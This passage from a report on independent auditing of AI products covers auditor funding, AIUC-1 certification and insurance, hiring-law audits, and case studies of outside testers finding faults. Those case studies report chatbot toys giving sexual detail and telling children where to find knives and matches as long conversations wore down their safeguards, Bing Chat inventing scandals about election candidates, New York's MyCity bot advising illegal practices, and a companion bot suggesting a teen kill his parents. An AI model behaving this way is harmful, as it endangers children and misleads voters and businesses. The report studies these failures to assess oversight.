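| Who pays | What the payer gains from finding | Who usually sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | That its product passes, or what to fix before customers notice | The company, which can advertise a pass and keep quiet about a failure |
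| A business customer | Faults that would cost it money or embarrass it | The customer, and perhaps the seller |
| An insurer | How large the claims are likely to be | The insurer and the policyholder |
| A charity or university | Something new about a product or a method | The public, though a study that finds nothing is harder to publish |
| A news organisation | Faults that its audience cares about | The public |
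| The state | Whether a company has followed a rule | Depends on the law |

Brundage and colleagues report that organisations that assess AI rely mostly on charitable money and payments from leading developers. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may drift towards results that please the client, sometimes without realising it. An evaluator that refuses payment but relies on a developer for inside access still has some reason to avoid awkward findings, because it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model.

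Independent funders have interests too. Universities and newsrooms benefit from publishing striking numbers, and Mount Sinai's 52% figure was reported much more widely than the perfect score on the four textbook emergencies. The broadcasters that tested news assistants had a stake in whether the assistants credited their sources properly, and poor sourcing was the most common fault they found. These interests don't make either finding wrong, but they help explain which faults auditors look for and which figure goes in the headline.

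### Why safety might sell

The case for market-driven audits starts with the problem that buyers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones. Suppose half the customer-service chatbots on sale are safe and worth $100 a month to a buyer, and the other half are unsafe and worth $40. Buyers will then pay no more than the average, $70, for any of them. If a safe chatbot costs $80 a month to provide, its maker loses money on every sale and eventually stops selling it, which leaves only the unsafe ones. George Akerlof and other economists worked out the theory of such markets in the 1970s.

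A trusted test can make the safe product profitable. If every safe chatbot passes and every unsafe one fails, a certified chatbot sells for $100, and its maker still earns $15 after a $5 test fee.

If the test is so lenient that half of the unsafe chatbots also pass, one in three certified chatbots is unsafe, and buyers will pay only $80 for a certified one. After the audit fee, the safe maker loses money again. But the makers of unsafe chatbots gain, because each pays $5 for an even chance of selling at $80 instead of $40. They therefore have good reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the auditor earns a fee from each of them.

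Insurance covers the risk that remains after testing. If a certified chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, the insurer must collect $10,000 a year to cover the expected loss, plus its own costs and profit. A repair that halves the chance of a claim saves the insurer $5,000 a year on average. If the insurer passes that saving on as a lower premium, the company has a reason to make the repair if it costs less than $5,000 a year.

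### A certificate with insurance attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, plans to offer standards, audits and liability cover together, Fortune (2025) reported at the company's launch. Its founder compared the plan to car crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than by carmakers such as Toyota.

AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, covers *AI agents*, which are systems that answer questions and also take actions for a user, such as issuing a refund. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

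Most public descriptions of AIUC-1 certification come from firms that sell part of the process. The company chooses which agents to certify. AIUC's own staff then look for gaps between the company's practices and the requirements, according to Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must also be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists tests for high-risk advice, bias, deception and answers outside the agent's intended job, which an outside party must repeat at least every three months. The certificate lasts a year, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

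Passing the certification makes a company eligible for insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, obtained a policy covering its voice agents' actions after a certification that required more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

If 5,000 independent tests produced no failure, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.06%. But simulated attacks are often variations on a few themes, so the true limit is probably higher. Like other red teaming, they also don't measure how often ordinary customers get bad answers, although frequent retesting is a strength.

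Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects mainly to AIUC's many roles. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, a job that outside bodies do under the main international standard for managing AI. The company being certified chooses its auditor and decides which of its products count as agents, so a certificate for one chatbot may not cover the one a customer uses. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

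AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to test carefully, because claims against badly tested agents would cost AIUC money. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a joint interview with Schellman, describes the tester as having "skin in the game". This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC pays the claims, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC as earning commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. AIUC would still suffer if heavy claims drove the partner away, but that penalty is weaker and slower than paying each claim itself, and AIUC receives its income from certificates and commissions first.

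A buyer can partly avoid the problem by reading the audit report instead of relying on the certificate. Zeltser advises checking which agent, tools and model version the auditors examined, and asking for the latest quarterly results.

### Licensed overseers or insurers?

AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can choose not to be audited. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes making companies buy oversight. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry lets people whom voters can't remove make decisions about values.

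Under their plan, the state would set the result it wants, such as hiring without unjustified differences between groups. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve that result, and require employers to hire one of them. The regulators would compete on price and method, and the state would audit their work. Clark works for Anthropic, a company that such regulators might oversee.

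In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil describes a bill in the US Congress that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, and a Connecticut law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers for a trial. Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier, so they would pick a lenient one, and competition would then lower standards. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that passed everyone, but to spot one it would need the same expertise it lacked when it turned to private verifiers.

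That last objection seems overstated where a government can measure the results. It can count traffic accidents, for example, and withdraw the licence of an overseer whose clients have too many, without understanding how their software works. The objection is much more convincing for rare disasters and for harms that leave no record, such as when a biased program rejects an applicant.

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm the developer caused, so it would lose money if it assessed the developer too generously. It could hire the same specialists a verifier would, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and make cover conditional on repairs. The state would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay.

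Weil admits that this fails for the largest disasters. An insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Brundage and colleagues also think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no payment model because there is so little evidence. Their many co-authors include Weil and two people from AIUC.

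### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers can only do this job if they are willing to sell the insurance, and many are preparing not to. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed such exclusions in 2026. One proposed wording would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover over a mere allegation that AI was involved. Insurers that have approval may still choose not to use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

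The first of insurers' three main difficulties is that past losses are a poor guide to future ones. A wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Claims may also arrive together, because thousands of companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims and will almost certainly get fewer than 30. If all the policies depend on one model with a 1% chance of a serious fault, it will probably get no claims but might get 1,000. The average is 10 in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs enough money to pay all 1,000 claims at once.

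Finally, insurers often don't know which models their customers use, or how carefully. Audits could help most with this. In a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the organisers found that answers rested mostly on opinion, not data.

Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI. AIUC's policies go up to $50 million per customer, and the German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate for one use, and the policy pays if the system does worse. This kind of insurance depends most directly on an application audit, because someone has to measure the errors before the two sides can agree on a price.

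Experience with cyber insurance suggests that having money at stake isn't enough to make insurers inspect their customers strictly. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to make their customers more secure. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. A company can shop around for an undemanding insurer much as it can for an undemanding auditor, even though the insurer has more to lose from leniency.

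### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Payment rules are easier to study in industries where someone can independently check auditors' findings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied these rules with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The factories chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator rarely checked the auditors' work. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But an audit often sold for less than the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

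The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A separate agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

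Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties.

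Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment without re-checks might have achieved little. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

Licensing schemes like Hadfield and Clark's could fail the way Gujarat's old system did. Auditors there could already lose their licences, but many reported falsely anyway because nobody was checking. This supports Weil's objection but not his remedy, since the experiment involved no insurers. Hadfield and Clark could reply that under their plan the state would audit the private regulators, which is roughly what the re-checks did to auditors in Gujarat.

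A similar scheme for chatbots would need some changes. A second team could put a random fifth of the auditor's questions to the same product within a day or two, before the developer had much chance to update it. The team would have to ask each question several times, because answers normally vary. This would expose invented or selected results, but not an auditor who had chosen easy questions, so the second team should also write some of its own. Gujarat's factories probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports, so an AI audit will have less effect if nobody can penalise a developer for a bad result.

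### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that relies heavily on such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in results by sex and race. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the software.

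The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

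For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that published nothing weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if the software outweighs other factors in the decision or can override them. An employer could therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not, and employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them.

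Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the software was fair, or that employers with bad results kept them private. Keeping a bad result private might cost an employer less than publishing it. The researchers calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not publishing, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination case.

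*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, reports that software suppliers were reluctant to release data for audits, although the law puts no duty on them. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. An auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that someone in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, and the study doesn't show that anyone did. Some firms earned more from advising clients than from auditing them, and the interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor should give advice at all.

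Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all the public audits they could find, 116 by early November 2024. The audits were very hard to locate because the city keeps no central list.

The city did little checking of its own. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also called the city's helpline posing as people with complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*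 that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, so the city will probably keep missing most violations if it relies on complaints.

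Even a careful audit of this type can miss discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so a New York-type audit would have found nothing wrong. Looking at each stage separately, the researchers found a ratio of 0.786 for shortlisting to jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. They also found persistent pay gaps in 15 of 20 sectors.

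The same measure would not have detected the inconsistent decisions in Gao and colleagues' résumé test. GPT-5.4-mini's decisions differed in 7% of pairs, but they favoured each name almost equally often, so the impact ratio was at least 0.96. An employer could publish that ratio as a favourable result.

### What a legal requirement adds

New York's experience is good evidence against letting companies decide whether they need an audit and then choose the auditor, but weaker evidence against mandated audits in general. Gujarat's audits were compulsory under both the old and new systems, and they became much more reliable when the state changed how auditors were paid and how their work was checked.

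A legal mandate to audit can reach companies that would never volunteer and force them to publish bad results along with good ones, which a market can't easily do. New York gave up much of the first advantage by letting employers decide whether the law applied to them, and much of the second by not collecting the reports or checking whose were missing.

Market-driven audits can change faster than legally required ones. AIUC says it updates its standard every quarter, while New York took more than a year to write the detailed rules for Local Law 144 and then had to delay enforcement. Buyers can also ask for tests of whatever worries them, whereas Local Law 144 covers sex and race but not age or disability. This flexibility also means two certificates may cover quite different things, so buyers can't easily compare them.

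The two approaches can work together. For example, a law could require a health chatbot to pass an independent test before a hospital buys it. A central fund, financed by a levy on companies, could pay the auditor, and a second team could repeat some of the questions. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits than happen now. The state would still need to decide what the test should cover, and someone would have to check the second team's work.

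### People who aren't the customer

A market rewards safety most when the person choosing the product is also the person it might hurt. Weil uses this to explain why UL, which tests electrical goods, has kept its reputation even though manufacturers pay it. People who buy a toaster don't want it to start a fire in their kitchen. But much of the harm from AI falls on people who didn't choose the product.

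Employers buy hiring software, but applicants bear its mistakes. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said it wasn't the auditor's job to meet applicants' needs as well as the client's. A jealous husband may be entirely satisfied with a chatbot that helps him track his wife's phone, even though it harms her. News assistants can also attribute a false story to a broadcaster that never bought or used them.

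Liability law can make insurers account for harm to some of these people. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination, and CSIS reports that insurance for employers still generally covers such claims when AI is involved. But an insurer pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim. Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, costing each of them $10,000, and one in 100 finds out, sues and recovers the loss. The harm is $10 million, but the insurer pays $100,000 before legal costs. Even a premium that matched this risk exactly would give the employer only about 1% of the financial incentive to fix the software that the full harm warrants.

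Contracts weaken the incentive further. Except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic pays $20,000 a year and a bad answer leads to a $1 million injury claim, the clinic could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. The clinic or its insurer has a strong reason to test the product, but less ability than OpenAI to fix it. Patients may bear the loss if the clinic is uninsured and can't pay.

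Some harms may be too small for any one person to file an insurance claim. A news assistant that gives a million readers a slightly misleading account of an election might do serious damage without costing any of them money. Insurers would have no need to raise premiums, and few readers would know to switch to a better product. Broadcasters, universities and charities can test for such faults without waiting for a claim, but they need another source of funding.

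## Do outside audits reveal problems before regulators act?

Outside audits sometimes reveal problems before regulators act. Two European non-profits published faults in Bing Chat's election answers five months before the European Commission asked Microsoft about such risks. Journalists also exposed a faulty New York City chatbot that no regulator seems to have pursued. But Italy's data protection authority restricted one companion chatbot, and a bereaved mother sued the maker of another, well before the best-known audit of such chatbots appeared.

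### Four dates for each product

Comparing auditors with regulators requires the dates of the product's release, the first public audit, the company's first change and the first regulatory act. A regulatory act can be an information request, investigation, order or statute aimed at the product, its maker or products of that kind. Older general laws don't count, because they would put the regulator first almost every time. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, dates from 2022 and covers risks to elections from large search engines, but Bing Chat didn't exist until 2023.

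| Product | Release | Audit published | First change by a company | First public regulatory act | Audit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, on elections | February 2023 | October 5, 2023 | early October 2023 | March 14, 2024 | 5 months |
| New York City's business chatbot | October 2023 | late March 2024 | by April 2, 2024 | none known | no regulator acted |
| Kumma, a talking teddy bear | before November 2025 | November 13, 2025 | November 14, 2025 | September 2025 (chatbots and children) or by November 2026 (toys) | −2 months, or up to 12 months |
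| Character.AI | 2022 | April 30, 2025 | before the audit | December 2024 | −4½ months |
| Replika | 2017 | April 30, 2025 | 2023 | February 2, 2023 | −27 months |

A minus sign means that the regulator acted first. Auditors can publish soon after a product is released. The Bing Chat audit came out after about eight months, the New York test after about five months, and the Mount Sinai paper on ChatGPT Health after only 47 days. But the companion chatbots had been available for years before they were audited.

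### Talking toys

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys that use commercial language models to talk to children. One couldn't stay connected to the internet, so the team fully tested only three: Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name; and Miko 3, a small robot.

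The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations of 10 minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that had an age setting. They also checked privacy, parental controls and what the toys did when a user wanted to stop playing.

In short exchanges, all three toys mostly deflected questions about sex and drugs. Kumma told the researchers where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3 gave likely places for matches and plastic bags, and Grok only for plastic bags. The toys differed most in long conversations. After a researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma described sexual practices in detail and introduced others that nobody had asked about. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations less likely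 to drift.

The report gives no failure rates. Murray and colleagues describe the printed answers as a sample and say that the toys answered the same question differently at different times. They also acknowledge that a small child is unlikely to bring up kink. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the researchers had switched it from its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to one from the French company Mistral. The test therefore shows that a toy on open sale could produce this material, but not how often a child would hear it.

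Others had noticed signs of these problems before PIRG did. Murray and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article from August 2025 in which a reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. PIRG added a documented test of named children's products, including one in which that weakness in long conversations had serious results.

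By November 14, a day after the report, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy also acted quickly, first promising to withdraw Kumma and then pausing sales of all its products for a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*. AFP soon found the bear back on sale on FoloToy's website for the same $99, running on a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance.

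PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light a match, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The improvement seems to have lasted. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. FoloToy had both audited its safeguards and changed the underlying model, so outsiders can't tell which helped.

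Alilo, which sells a plastic bunny for children as young as 3, fared worse after a similar warning. After PIRG's tests in 2025, the company said it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and suggested where to find bleach and knives. A stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a 10-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

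PIRG's toy audit probably came some months before regulators acted on chatbot toys, and at most about a year before, but regulators were already looking into chatbots' effects on children. In September 2025, two months before the audit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots might affect children and teenagers. That inquiry wasn't about toys. Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a blog post and so a fairly weak source, reports that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from January 1. *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season* (Coleman, 2026) describes a wider crackdown by governors and retailers.

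### Election answers

Microsoft's Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot, combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with web search. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested the information it gave voters about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. AlgorithmWatch announced the first findings in *ChatGPT and Co* (2023) on October 5, three days before the two German votes. The two groups published the full study, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), in December.

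Political scientists and journalists from public broadcasters helped draft questions that local voters might type. The team sent the resulting 3,515 prompts through automated browsers that looked like ordinary visitors in Germany or Switzerland. This tested the real product, but Bing's bot detection interrupted the collection so often that only 867 of the prompts got through. Repeated runs of those gave 5,759 answers, and thirteen coders classified 1,374 of them.

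The researchers found a factual error in 31% of the answers and an evasion in 39%. The other 30% were accurate. In one early test, reported by AlgorithmWatch, the chatbot put a Bavarian party at 4% in the polls when that day's forecasts had it between 12% and 17%. It also invented scandals, including a false accusation that a Swiss candidate had taken money from a lobbying group to promote cannabis products.

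| Language | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors among answers that weren't evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| German | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts. When the chatbot gave a straight answer, it was wrong about equally often in French and German, and about twice as often as in English. The raw error rate is much lower in French than in German only because the chatbot evaded more than half of the French questions.

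The 31% figure is less reliable than the sample size suggests. The team asked nine questions repeatedly, and these supplied 372 of the 1,374 answers (27%), so the result depends heavily on how the chatbot handled them. Usually only one coder judged each answer, with a second consulted on doubtful cases, and the study gives no measure of agreement between coders. The products have also changed a great deal since 2023. These limitations do not excuse Bing Chat, which gave wrong election dates and lists of candidates when a search would have found the correct information.

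AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the failed prompts before publishing its first findings. The company replied that it had corrected some of the answers. The researchers then tested the product again, which few auditors have done, using the prompts Microsoft had seen and 14 that it hadn't.

Some of the chatbot's answers had improved. It now reported polls more accurately and gave a short, correct account of a scandal about an antisemitic leaflet in Bavaria, but it refused to answer a different question about the politician involved. A German question that had earlier led it to recommend extremist channels on the messaging app Telegram now got a stock refusal in English all three times. It still made up allegations against candidates and matched Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons. In another made-up answer, it cited AlgorithmWatch's own press release about its errors.

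This looks like patching of individual topics, though the researchers call the retest exploratory and it was too small to give rates.

The Commission made its first request 161 days after the first findings. On March 14, 2024, it asked eight large platforms and search engines how they were limiting the risks of generative AI. Irish Legal News' *EU asks online platforms how they’re minimising AI risks* lists false answers and attempts to influence elections among those risks. On May 17 the Commission sent Microsoft a legally binding request for information because it suspected that Bing might have broken the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). Microsoft told Euronews (2024) that it had been cooperating fully.

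The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or formal proceedings over Bing's election answers since then. AlgorithmWatch kept testing. It reports that, before a later round of German state elections, Google objected to its use of the API to question Gemini and said it couldn't reproduce the results in the app.

### A city chatbot that told businesses to break the law

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from small businesses. In late March 2024 the investigative newsroom The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot told reporters that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers.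 Earlier that month, officials on a public panel had presented the chatbot as a safe source of information.

In this modest test, the reporters asked questions that a shop owner or landlord might ask and compared the answers with the law, which is clear in these cases. A handful of wrong answers can't establish an error rate, but a business could be fined for following just one of them.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said that it needed real-world use to improve, and by April 2 the site had a stronger warning not to treat its answers as legal advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Such a warning protects the city more than it protects users, who went to the chatbot to find out what the law allowed.

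No regulator seems to have stepped in, and it's not obvious which one would have, since the city ran the chatbot and its own agencies enforce some of the rules it got wrong. The city didn't decide to drop the chatbot until it had a new mayor, 22 months after journalists first reported the problems. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and said that ending it would help close a budget gap.

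### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character, and many teenagers use them. On April 30, 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, announced in *AI Companions Decoded* that these products posed "unacceptable risks" to anyone under 18. The non-profit had tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others with the help of psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab.

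In *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a US Senate committee how Common Sense Media tests chatbots. Its staff set up accounts that look like teenagers' and try conversations about self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises. The organisation then publishes a rating rather than a failure rate. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated Character.AI "Unacceptable" while noting that it already had some guardrails for teenagers. Parents can use that rating directly, but it is much less useful to researchers who want to know whether the product has improved since.

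The harm was already public when the audit came out. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company in October 2024. In Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids’ Friends*, Common Sense Media itself recalled a Texas case in which a companion chatbot had suggested to a 17-year-old that he kill his parents. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Character.AI in December 2024. Garcia was also already campaigning for a new law. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (2025) shows her speaking at the California state capitol on April 8, three weeks before the audit.

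Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had acted more than two years earlier, ordering Replika's developer on February 2, 2023, to stop processing Italian users' data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 491*, the authority's own tests showed that Replika had no age checks and didn't stop minors from using it. But Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot* says the order followed a series of press reports about risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. So outsiders did report the risks first in Italy, but through the press rather than a structured audit.

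The Garante relied on data protection rules rather than a law about AI. Those rules require a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. The case took another two years to produce a €5 million fine, which Insurance Journal reported in *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (May 2025). The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, notes that Replika's new age checks still had several faults.

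More action followed the Common Sense Media audit. The FTC's September 2025 inquiry covered Character.AI as well as OpenAI, and in October California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. The state's legislature was already considering bills when the audit appeared, according to CSBA's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*. Two US senators announced a federal bill, the GUARD Act, that would ban companion chatbots for minors. In November Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

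The audit came too late to give warning, but it was still useful because a lawsuit describes only what happened to one family. Auditors can check whether a stranger who opens a new account gets similar responses and whether rival products have the same faults. Common Sense Media (2025) also kept testing and reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but were still missing signs of other mental health conditions.

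Auditors were ahead of regulators on elections but behind on companion chatbots, probably because election errors are easier to detect. Anyone with a new account can check an election date in a minute. An unhealthy attachment to a chatbot develops in private over months, and a tester with a new account has no such history. Parents often can't see it either. Torney told the senators that seven in ten teenagers report using AI chatbots, but that only 37% of parents know their teenager does.

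### Who found the faults, and who paid

Charities, journalists and families found most of the problems. Donors paid for PIRG's toy tests. The Markup and THE CITY, which reported the New York story together after the first article, are non-profit newsrooms. The Bing Chat audit received money from two foundations, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz and the Open Society Foundations, and from Germany's research ministry. The German government therefore paid for part of the audit, though none of its regulators chose the target. University researchers helped with the election and companion tests but didn't lead either.

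Paid certifiers and insurers don't seem to have been the source of any public discovery of a fault in a deployed chatbot. They may still find faults, but a client can repair these privately and has little reason to publicise them. Paid audits may well make products safer, but so far the public can't rely on them for warnings.

The non-profits PIRG and Common Sense Media both campaign for tighter rules, and frightening results help their campaigns. But PIRG prints long extracts from its conversations, so readers can see which ideas the researcher introduced and which first appeared in the bear's replies. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics released all the prompts they ran and the labels they assigned, so anyone can recalculate the 31% figure.

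### Did the audits cause the response?

An audit doesn't necessarily cause the actions that follow it. Kumma is the strongest case for a causal link. OpenAI acted within a day, told PIRG directly, and gave a reason that matched the finding. FoloToy said it was suspending sales after "the concerns raised in your report". The U.S. PIRG Education Fund was almost certainly right to tell its supporters that this was "a direct result of our report".

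It is harder to say who got Amazon to remove chatbot toys a year later. PIRG released its 2026 report in mid-November. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the flagged toys by November 21. On November 23 more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling chatbot toys altogether. Amazon first answered that its sellers had to obey the law. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that by December 3 Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys needed advance approval.

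Several groups could claim credit for Amazon's removal of the toys. The advocacy group Fairplay, which helped organise the letter, presented the removal as proof of what parents and activists can do. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, mentions that NBC News had run its own tests, in which a plush cat described atrocities in graphic detail. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, had also tested toys, and it headlined its report *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026).

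The flagged toys disappeared before the letter, so the letter can't have caused their removal. The wider removal came after the letter and went well beyond what the tests had found. It included toys from Miko and Curio, whose products had been much more guarded than Kumma about sex in PIRG's 2025 tests. Amazon hasn't said why it removed them, but the decision looks more like a response to pressure over the whole category just before Christmas than to any one test result. It might also have been a response to the coming law in California.

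There is little evidence that the AlgorithmWatch audit caused the European Commission to act. The Commission's March 2024 requests went to eight services, only one of which the audit had tested, and also asked about deepfakes and other risks the audit hadn't covered. The binding request in May had a separate explanation, since the Commission said Bing had left documents out of its earlier answer. The audit may have drawn attention to the problem, but the European Parliament elections due in June 2024 would have given the Commission reason to ask without it.

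Character.AI's biggest change seems to have resulted more from lawsuits than from outside audits. Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, says in a presentation that the company ended open-ended chat for minors after lawsuits linking it to teenage suicides. This is fairly good evidence because Robb's own organisation had published the rival explanation.

### The cases nobody hears about

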